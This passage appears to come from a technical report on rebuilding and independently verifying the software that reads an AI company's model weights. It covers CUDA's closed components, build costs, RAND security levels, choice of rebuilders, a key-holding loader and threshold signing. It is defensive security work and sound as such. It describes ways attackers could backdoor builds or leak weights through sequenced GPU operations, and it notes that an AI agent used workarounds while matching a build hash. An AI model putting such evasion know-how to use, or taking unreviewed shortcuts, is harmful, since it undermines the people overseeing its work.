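| nvcc's GPU compiler and ptxas | Turn CUDA code into PTX and cubins | Pin |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN | Multiply matrices and run common neural-network operations | Pin |
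| User-space driver | Passes work from programs to the GPU and translates PTX | Pin |
| GPU firmware | Runs on the GPU's own control processors | Pin |

Nix compiles most of its software from source, but it packages NVIDIA's prebuilt copy of nvcc, as shown by the recipe changed by Lepage, in *[Backport release-25.11] cudaPackages.cuda_nvcc*. The *Hermetic CUDA overview* from OpenXLA, a collection of open-source compilers for machine learning, describes builds that request exact versions, such as CUDA 12.3.2 and cuDNN 9.1.1, instead of using whatever is on the machine. Requesting an exact version helps, but only a hash rules out a different file with the same version number.

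Pinning protects a company if someone replaces NVIDIA's files on one builder's machine or sends one customer a special copy. It doesn't help if NVIDIA's own build machines add malicious code, because every customer then pins the same bad file. The closed components that would worry a careful security team most are cuBLAS and the user-space driver, because parts of them run on the host inside the inference server, with the same access to the weights and the network as the server.

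A rebuilt file can contain vendor code too. On Linux, nvcc by default copies NVIDIA's closed CUDA runtime library into each program. Two builders with the same toolkit will get the same copy, so a match is no evidence of what the library's code does. The option `--cudart shared` keeps the library in a separate file, which makes it easier to distinguish code that people have rebuilt from code they have only pinned.

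An accidental bug shows how a closed assembler can weaken the evidence from a matching rebuild. In the release notes for CUDA 12.9, NVIDIA warned that since version 12.8 the compiler had miscompiled certain matrix multiplications, which could then access memory illegally. The source of such a function could be correct, and every rebuilder with that toolkit could still get the same faulty cubin. NVIDIA suggested switching off optimization in the assembler, ptxas, which would presumably slow the functions down. A deliberate change to ptxas would spread the same way, probably with fewer crashes to draw attention to it.

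Reading the machine code is possible but slow. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Features Archive*, the user-space driver, the runtime and cuBLAS have come with obfuscated symbol names since CUDA 12.3. These names make it easier to trace what the software does and to exchange debugging information with NVIDIA, but an outside reader can't learn from them what each function is for.

### What open alternatives change

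NVIDIA's kernel modules run at the operating system's most privileged level, where malicious code could read any program's memory. Since CUDA 12.6, the default Linux installation has used the open-source version of these modules, which supports GPUs from the Turing generation (2018) onward. Companies can therefore compile this very sensitive component themselves, but the user-space driver and the firmware remain closed-source.

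The open-source compiler Clang can compile CUDA files in place of nvcc. Anyone can inspect the code it uses to produce PTX, but it still relies on NVIDIA's ptxas to turn the PTX into a cubin. Builders could compare the PTX first. A match wouldn't depend on NVIDIA's GPU compiler, and only the ptxas step would be left to examine.

Clang's developers have faced the same conflict between unique and repeatable names. Huber (2022), in *[Cuda] Use fallback method to mangle externalized decls if no CUID given*, defended a method that builds a name from the variable, a file ID, a device ID and a line number. The names clash if someone compiles one file twice and links both results. Huber thought this was rare enough to accept, and noted that avoiding it completely would take something like a unique ID for every compilation. Another developer, who posts as tra, replied that nvcc's varying output had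 been a problem when they used it, and that unexplained differences raise alarms that someone has to investigate.

Huber called builds with this method perfectly reproducible as long as the source tree stays the same. But if the filesystem assigns the file and device IDs, someone rebuilding on another computer would get different ones. Users can supply their own identifier instead, much like a seed in nvcc.

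For matrix multiplication, open code can replace a closed library. Yang and Deng worked out the exact order of arithmetic in cuBLAS by studying its behavior, and wrote equivalent functions in Triton. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the functions' results matched cuBLAS bit for bit every time. They were at least as fast as code from torch.compile on matrix sizes typical of language models. A company could therefore stop using cuBLAS for these operations without changing its models' answers, though the Triton version still needs ptxas. The matching results don't verify NVIDIA's cuBLAS file, because a malicious library can return correct numbers.

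ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, goes furthest toward being open source. Its compiler and main libraries are open, and Debian packages the compiler, rocm-llvm, along with a library for compiling GPU code at run time. Source code alone doesn't guarantee a matching build, or even a successful one. Reproducible Builds' *rocblas* page lists a failed October 2025 build of an experimental version of rocBLAS, AMD's counterpart to cuBLAS. ROCm can also compile code on the server, where it has the same problem as CUDA, and AMD's GPUs still run closed firmware. None of this is a reason for a company to replace thousands of NVIDIA GPUs it already owns, but it could influence the next purchase.

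### Whether Debian's rebuilders cover CUDA

Debian keeps pytorch-cuda, its CUDA version of PyTorch, in contrib, the section for free software that depends on non-free software. A script generates it from the ordinary PyTorch package, as Zhou (2025) explains in its changelog.

Maintainers usually compile a contrib package themselves, instead of leaving it to Debian's build machines, if building it requires non-free software, according to a comment by sthibaul (2025) in *Debian's exceptions to packages built on buildds are the non-free packages*. Debian's *News for package pytorch-cuda* fits this, as the uploads in early 2025 included compiled packages as well as source. Users therefore depended on one developer's computer, which rebuilders are supposed to end.

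Debian's rebuilders probably don't check this package. Levsen (2025), in *reproduce.debian.net rebuilding what is distributed from ftp.debian*, describes the aim as making all free software reproducible, and a rebuilder would also have to install NVIDIA's non-free toolkit. Debian removed pytorch-cuda from testing in November 2025, six months before it began blocking packages whose rebuilds don't match, so the rule did not protect the version that users had installed from testing. A company that wants a second build of PyTorch with CUDA will probably have to organize it itself.

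### What it would cost

The Debian packager reported in 2023 that PyTorch took about one hour to build without CUDA and roughly six hours with it, on an IBM POWER machine with eight cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. These times are only a rough guide for a modern server because the processor was an IBM POWER and today's PyTorch has more GPU code.

The estimate below rests on these assumptions, all of them illustrative except the build time:

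- Three builders each compile every release from scratch.
- An eight-core machine costs $0.50 an hour.
- The company releases once a week, or once a day in the most demanding case.
- The full set of weight-reading code takes up to ten times as long to compile as PyTorch did in 2023.
- An engineer costs $400,000 a year, including overheads.
- Two engineers work for a year to make the builds match, and half an engineer's time keeps them matching afterward. Two engineer-years is about 12 times what Perry needed for Tor Browser.
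- The company spends $1 billion a year on GPUs for running its models.

The machine cost is hours per build × builders × releases × price per hour.

| Yearly cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Machines, weekly releases, build time from 2023 | 6 × 3 × 52 × $0.50 | $468 |
| Machines, weekly releases, ten times the work | 60 × 3 × 52 × $0.50 | $4,680 |
| Machines, daily releases, ten times the work | 60 × 3 × 365 × $0.50 | $32,850 |
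| Engineers, first year | 2 × $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Engineers, later years | 0.5 × $400,000 | $200,000 |
| GPUs running 1% slower | 1% × $1 billion | $10 million |

Machine time is a small part of the cost of rebuilding. Even in the most demanding case, engineers cost about 24 times as much as machines in the first year and six times as much in later years. Engineers would still cost more if either the machine price or the build time were five times the estimate.

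Slower releases are harder to put a price on. A 60-hour build would delay an urgent security fix by two and a half days. But the builders can work at the same time. A 128-core machine would also need under four hours if the work divided evenly, for roughly the same total cost. Each builder could also keep its own compiled files from the last release and recompile only what had changed. If the builders shared those files, they would no longer be independent. Mismatches would probably cause worse delays, since someone has to explain each one before the release.

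Lost optimizations could easily cost more than everything else. On a $1 billion fleet, a 0.02% slowdown costs as much as the half-time engineer. Switching off autotuning and accepting slower GPU functions would therefore be expensive, but a company that tuned its functions before each release and saved the settings might lose almost nothing. The engineering work is worth paying for largely because it avoids the slowdown.

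AI agents should lower the labor cost considerably. They are well suited to finding out why two files differ, because they can check whether they have succeeded by comparing hashes. Claude matched Bitcoin Core's official hash in this way, but it used some workarounds, so people would still have to review an agent's changes. If agents did three-quarters of the engineers' work, and their own usage cost little, labor would fall to $200,000 in the first year and $50,000 a year after that, which is still more than the machines would cost. Agents could also help tune GPU functions before each release or write open replacements for closed libraries, but they can't rebuild ptxas or the driver without NVIDIA's source code.

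## Who could rebuild the secret code that reads an AI company's weights

Volunteers can rebuild Bitcoin Core and Debian because anyone may download the source. An AI company keeps much of its weight-reading code secret, so it would have to choose who rebuilds it. The company would also have to arrange the rebuild on its own initiative, because the main guidelines for protecting model weights don't include a second build.

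### What the security levels ask for

The best-known guidelines are in *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024), a US research organization, interviewed 32 experts. It defines five security levels, each aimed at stronger attackers than the one before, and lists the measures that would roughly achieve each level. These are the measures closest to build security:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that bear on builds |
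|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Check the reputation of important software before using it |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Follow the US standards institute's guidelines for secure development |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Have two people approve changes to sensitive code, and compare running software with a hashed reference copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Use only software that meets SLSA Level 3, and run only audited, signed code in the protected hardware that decrypts the weights |
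| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Build all software internally or get it from an extremely reliable source |

None of the five levels includes a second build or a reproducible one. SL4 relies on SLSA Level 3, which means a single hardened builder. RAND calls this "far from a guarantee" because SLSA doesn't rule out malicious source code. The reference copy at SL3 exposes later changes to a server, but if a compromised builder produced that copy, every server would match it.

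RAND also wants independent layers of defense, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. This principle is a good argument for a second build, because code signing, hardware attestation and the release of the decryption key aren't independent. All three accept whatever the builder produced, so an attacker who controls the builder gets past all of them.

A limit on how much data can leave the servers would still work. At SL4, RAND suggests a hardware limit of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At four bytes per token (a piece of a word), the protected system could send only about 400 tokens a second. A single busy server can produce more than that, so a public chatbot would struggle to operate under the limit. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether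 such limits are practical. A company that can't accept them depends more heavily on its software being free of secret code.

A later draft standard for the highest level is stricter about what may run. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written with input from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks where nothing runs unless someone has specifically allowed it. Developers couldn't write or try out code there, and "all code must complete testing and signing before enclave deployment". The rule also covers the individual operations that run on the AI chips.

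The draft doesn't mention reproducible or independent builds. The omission is weak evidence about what its writers want, because version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. But Thiergart and colleagues do apply the same reasoning to network equipment. They require two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, wherever two sites connect, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. A company that pays for two unrelated encryption devices could reasonably be expected to pay for two unrelated builders.

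### What AI companies have published

Anthropic has at least endorsed the idea in principle. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run a model inside a trusted execution environment, so that even the cloud company hosting it can't read the weights. It warns that the build environment is an attractive target, because an attacker there could insert code exactly where the weights are decrypted. It gives three ways to check that the compiled program matches its source:

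- **Reproducible builds.** Several parties build the program and compare the results.
- **Binary analysis.** Experts use tools such as BinDiff to compare the compiled program with the source.
- **A ready-made program.** A third party or an open-source project publishes a program that others have already checked by one of these methods.

For reproducible builds, the match has to cover the compiled program, the container image and the final package for the protected hardware.

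These are design principles, and the paper doesn't report that Anthropic builds its own software this way. The headline goals in the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, don't include a second build. One goal covers a long list of security improvements due by July 2027, which could include build controls. Anthropic withholds some details to avoid helping attackers, so it is unclear whether it already has someone rebuild this code. Other AI companies would have the same reason to keep quiet.

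The roadmap describes a related check. Anthropic now signs all token traffic between its internal systems, and it has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. This could reveal that someone had swapped the model or altered its answers, but it wouldn't reveal a server that answers correctly while copying the weights, which is the attack a second build could expose.

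### What outsiders can check in private AI services

Some services let users check the software because users don't want to trust the operator with their data. The best-known AI example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices. Apple announced it in 2024 and promised to publish the compiled software of every production release and record its hashes in a transparency log. A user's device would refuse to send data to a server running anything else. Researchers can analyze the published software, and Apple has released the source code of some security-critical parts, but they can't rebuild the whole system because most of the source is closed. Apple would find it hard to secretly give one user a special version. But a backdoor added by its build machines would also be in the published software, and researchers would have to find it by reading machine code.

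Open-source services can go further by letting anyone rebuild their protected programs and check that the servers are running them. *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, examines the reproducible builds of such programs for the messaging app Signal and the cryptocurrency MobileCoin. Trail of Bits called rebuilding them difficult and used Nix to make it easier. Turnkey, a company that manages cryptographic keys, built its protected programs with StageX for the same reason. Brousseau argues in *Reproducible builds made easy* that attestation means little without a reproducible build.

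Under Cohere's *Security Model*, attestation lets customers of the AI company's encrypted service have their connection refused if someone has replaced the expected program with different code. Attestation alone doesn't help if the expected program was malicious from the start. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious system image from the model's provider among the threats that NVIDIA's protected hardware does not stop.

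Demand for private AI services could give companies a commercial reason to make their builds checkable. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such a service by mid-2027 at about 70%. It notes that the same protected hardware can guard both users' questions and the weights. If, to reassure its users, a company publishes the program that runs on this hardware, outsiders could rebuild it, which would also help protect the weights.

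Much of the program may not need to be secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that receives the model's weights and design as encrypted data. Such a loader contains no secrets, works for many models and rarely has to change. But a company's fastest GPU functions often reflect the design of its models. If those functions are also delivered as encrypted data, outsiders can't check some of the code that reads the weights.

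### Choosing a rebuilder for secret source

Every additional rebuilder is another place from which the secret code could leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that the techniques behind an AI model are harder to contain than its weights, because they are spread across source code, documents and people's heads. A thief may need only a short conversation or a look at a screen. A rebuilder does not need the weights, however, so using an outside one would not break RAND's rule that third parties must never have access to them.

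| Rebuilder | What it adds | What it still shares with the company | Added exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second internal team with its own machines and administrators | Protection if the main build team is hacked or bribed | Executives, hiring and often the office network | Small, since employees already have the source |
| Outside firm under contract | Protection from most company insiders | Often the same source server and vendor files | Another organization that spies can target |
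| Government body | Protection from commercial pressure, and possibly better vetting of staff | The same source server and vendor files | The state gets the source, and perhaps influence over releases |

An internal team is the easiest place to start. It would have caught malware like that used against SolarWinds, if the malware had infected only the main build machines. The team needs its own accounts and administrators, and an AI agent that maintains both sets of machines counts as a shared administrator. The main weakness is that both teams ultimately answer to the same executives. RAND takes the risk of disloyal leaders seriously enough to recommend that employees be told how to report suspicions outside the company, for instance to the FBI.

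An outside firm removes that weakness but brings its own risks. According to the newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor. The same post reports that Anthropic had accidentally published the source of its coding tool Claude Code, so keeping everything in-house doesn't prevent leaks either. At SL3 and above, RAND expects any supplier that can reach sensitive material to be as secure as the company, a standard few small firms could meet against state hackers.

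The earlier formula for the risk from *n* builders, c + (1 − c)pⁿ, gives a rough idea of when the outside firm is worth using. Suppose the company uses two builders and an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling any one of them (p = 0.05). Let the chance of a shared weakness, c, be 0.01 if the second builder is another internal team and 0.002 if it is an outside firm. These values are illustrative.

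| Second builder | Calculation | Chance of a malicious release |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025 | 1.25% |
| Outside firm | 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.0025 | 0.45% |

The outside firm lowers the risk of losing the weights by 0.8 percentage points. If using it adds a 2% chance that the source leaks, the firm is worth using only if losing the weights would be at least two and a half times as bad as losing the source. If better precautions cut the chance of a leak to 0.5%, the firm is worth using even if losing the source would be somewhat worse than losing the weights.

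Such precautions are possible because a rebuilder only has to report a hash. The firm could put its own machine in a locked room at the AI company, with no network connection. The source would go in on a disc that can't be rewritten, and only a 64-character hash would come out, which a person could copy by hand. The firm's staff would have to control the machine for the check to be independent, but they would have no reason to read the source. The company could also share only the code that reads the weights, not its training methods. Running the firm's build in a trusted execution environment, as Hugenroth and colleagues do with their builds, might even stop the machine's operators from reading the source.

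A government body makes the most sense at SL5, which RAND thinks companies can't reach without help from national security agencies. Nevo likewise argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't provide enough security. An intelligence agency may know about attacks that companies don't, but it may also want access to the models, and a company with customers abroad would have trouble explaining the agency's role. The agency would be safer as a third builder alongside an internal team and a private firm. If a release needed two matching builds, the agency could not approve a malicious file by itself.

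Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company could also rebuild the code. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. Its roadmap doesn't mention builds as part of their work. The company plans to publish a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on what access such evaluators need and how to protect their independence.

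Rebuilding the code would be a sensible addition to the evaluators' work. They would already be inside the company, so they would expose the source less than a new firm would, and repeating a finished build takes much less expertise than evaluating a model. But they would need a machine that the company's administrators can't control. An evaluator that held source code from several AI companies would also become a more valuable target for attackers.

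### One inference server, part by part

How much a rebuilder could check depends on what the server contains. A company might run its own inference server, written in Python and C++, on NVIDIA GPUs. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes such a setup on an H100, where one process on the CPU handles the users' text and the weights and starts the GPU's work.

In the table, "rebuildable" means that others have already produced matching builds of similar software. "Fixable" means that the company has the source but must do some work first. The company can do no more than pin the closed components.

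| Component | Status | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Web front end and text processing | Rebuildable | Fix timestamps and library versions |
| Python and basic system libraries | Rebuildable | Take them from a distribution such as Debian, Nix or StageX |
| Inference server | Fixable | Remove build paths, dates and random ordering |
| PyTorch and NCCL | Fixable | Copy the toolchain exactly and give the CUDA compiler a fixed seed for each file |
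| The company's own GPU functions | Fixable | Compile them before release and turn off compilation on the server |
| Linux kernel and NVIDIA's open modules | Fixable | Use a fixed configuration and attach signatures separately |
| Finished system image | Fixable | Delete logs and caches, and fix the file order |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN | Pinned | Record the hashes, or replace some functions with open code |
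| NVIDIA's user-space driver | Pinned | Record the hash |
| GPU firmware and processor microcode | Pinned | Record the versions and check them through attestation |

The company could therefore rebuild seven of the ten components, though the GPU code in them would still pass through NVIDIA's closed assembler. Everything in the table can read the weights, or could if it were malicious. RAND's SL4 requires an audit of the source code behind all hardware, and RAND mentions GPUs as a particularly large gap. It also expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict security review because they depend on so much other software.

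### A small program that alone holds the key

The company can shorten the list by giving the decryption key to one small program and keeping everything else away from the weights. Based on the design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it could work like this:

1. The small program starts in a trusted execution environment and creates a temporary pair of keys.
2. The hardware signs a report that contains the program's measurement and the temporary public key.
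3. A key service checks that the measurement belongs to an approved program. It encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back.
4. The program decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU.
5. The rest of the server sends the program tokens and gets tokens back.

The small program has to be the only software that can send instructions to the GPU, because any software that can start work on the GPU can also make it copy its memory. If the program decrypted the weights and then passed them to PyTorch, the key would stay secret, but PyTorch and everything loaded with it could still copy the weights.

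With this design, the web front end, the text processing, Python, PyTorch and most of the inference server no longer have access to the weights. A malicious version of any of them could still spy on users, but it could steal the model only through the model's answers. The rebuilders could concentrate on the program that still reads the weights, which might have thousands of lines instead of millions.

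The GPU functions stay on the list. A GPU has to multiply the user's input by the weights, and it can't do that at useful speed while the weights are encrypted. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too slow for large models. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that protecting the main processor isn't enough, since the weights also pass through the GPU's memory. The driver and firmware also stay on the list, as does NCCL if the model is spread over several GPUs.

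Newer hardware could remove the driver from the list. If the GPU held the key and decrypted the weights itself, software on the main processor would only pass along encrypted data. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't do this yet, according to Thiergart and colleagues, because they rely on a trusted execution environment in the main processor to isolate their memory. Thiergart and colleagues also describe a way around signed GPU code, in which an attacker runs individually harmless operations in an order that leaks the weights. The small program should therefore allow only fixed sequences of operations.

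The design suits a public chatbot better than a research lab. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging and studying how models work need full access to the weights. For those uses, an isolated network may protect a company better than rebuilding experimental code that changes every hour.

### Signing only after the hashes match

A second build protects the weights only if a mismatch can stop a release. The simplest way to do this is for the signing service to refuse any file unless the builders produced identical copies of it. Google's Borg already withholds credentials from programs that don't comply with its policy, and this rule would add matching builds to the policy's requirements.

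Suppose the company has three builders: its main build service, a second internal team and an outside firm. For each release, they would go through these steps:

1. Two people approve the source. A release manager publishes its exact revision, *r*, and a list *e* of hashes for every tool, dependency and pinned vendor file.
2. Each builder gets the source from its own copy of the repository, checks the revision and compiles it.
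3. Each builder publishes H(hash ‖ random number), where H is a hash function. This commits the builder to a result without revealing it.
4. When all the commitments are in, or a deadline has passed, the builders reveal their hashes and random numbers in signed statements that also name *r* and *e*.
5. The signing service checks the statements and signs the file if the rule below allows it.

The commitments stop a builder from copying another builder's hash. Without them, a builder could wait for the first hash, repeat it, and be paid by the company without checking anything.

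If hᵢ is the hash that builder *i* reports, the service signs a file with hash *h* only if

- at least *k* builders reported hᵢ = h for the same *r* and *e*, and
- no builder reported a different hash for them.

The two conditions treat a missing result differently from a conflicting one. With k = 2, the outcomes are:

| Main service | Internal team | Outside firm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | h | h | Sign |
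| h | h | No answer | Sign, and have the firm finish its build |
| h | h | Different hash | Hold the release |
| h | No answer | No answer | Wait |

An attacker who controlled two builders could try to knock the third offline, so the third must always finish its build later. If its hash differs, the servers should stop running the release. This might come too late to save the weights, so a cautious company could set k to 3, requiring all three builders to agree, for the small program that holds the key. That program should change rarely, so the occasional delay would do little harm.

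The signing service could become the next single point of failure, since anyone who controls it could sign a file without consulting the builders. The key service should therefore check the builders' statements itself before it releases the key to the weights. The key service also needs protection from its own administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker with a cloud administrator's account could edit the key service's policy and decrypt the weights without running an altered program. At SL4 and above, RAND wants the key created and kept inside the trusted execution environment, which would prevent that attack. The key service should also refuse old releases with known flaws, which would otherwise pass its checks because their builds matched and their signatures are still valid.

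### Urgent patches and mismatches

Rebuilding need not delay most security fixes. RAND gives companies seven days to install critical updates on production systems at SL3. At SL4, it adds a wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights can take effect, so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers can't approve a malicious change overnight. The builders can start compiling as soon as someone proposes the change. If a full build takes four hours on a large machine, the hashes will be ready long before the wait ends. Even a 60-hour build started after a 24-hour wait would finish in three and a half days, within the seven-day limit.

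A mismatch is more likely to cause a delay. The company can keep running the last release that matched while engineers look for the cause, unless attackers are already exploiting the flaw that the new release fixes. It then has to choose between keeping a release with a known flaw and installing one that may contain a backdoor. It could take the affected servers offline, or let two senior security staff approve the new release if two builds match and a third differs. Such an exception should apply to only one hash, expire within a few days and be reviewed by someone outside the build team. Debian's release team has let packages through on a guess that flaky tools were to blame, which is understandable for a volunteer project but too risky for a program that can copy a company's most valuable model.

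No exception should allow a release that only one builder has produced, because an attacker who controls that builder could invent an emergency to justify it. There would be no exceptions at all at SL5, where RAND's rule is that nobody may breach security policy, even if the system is down.
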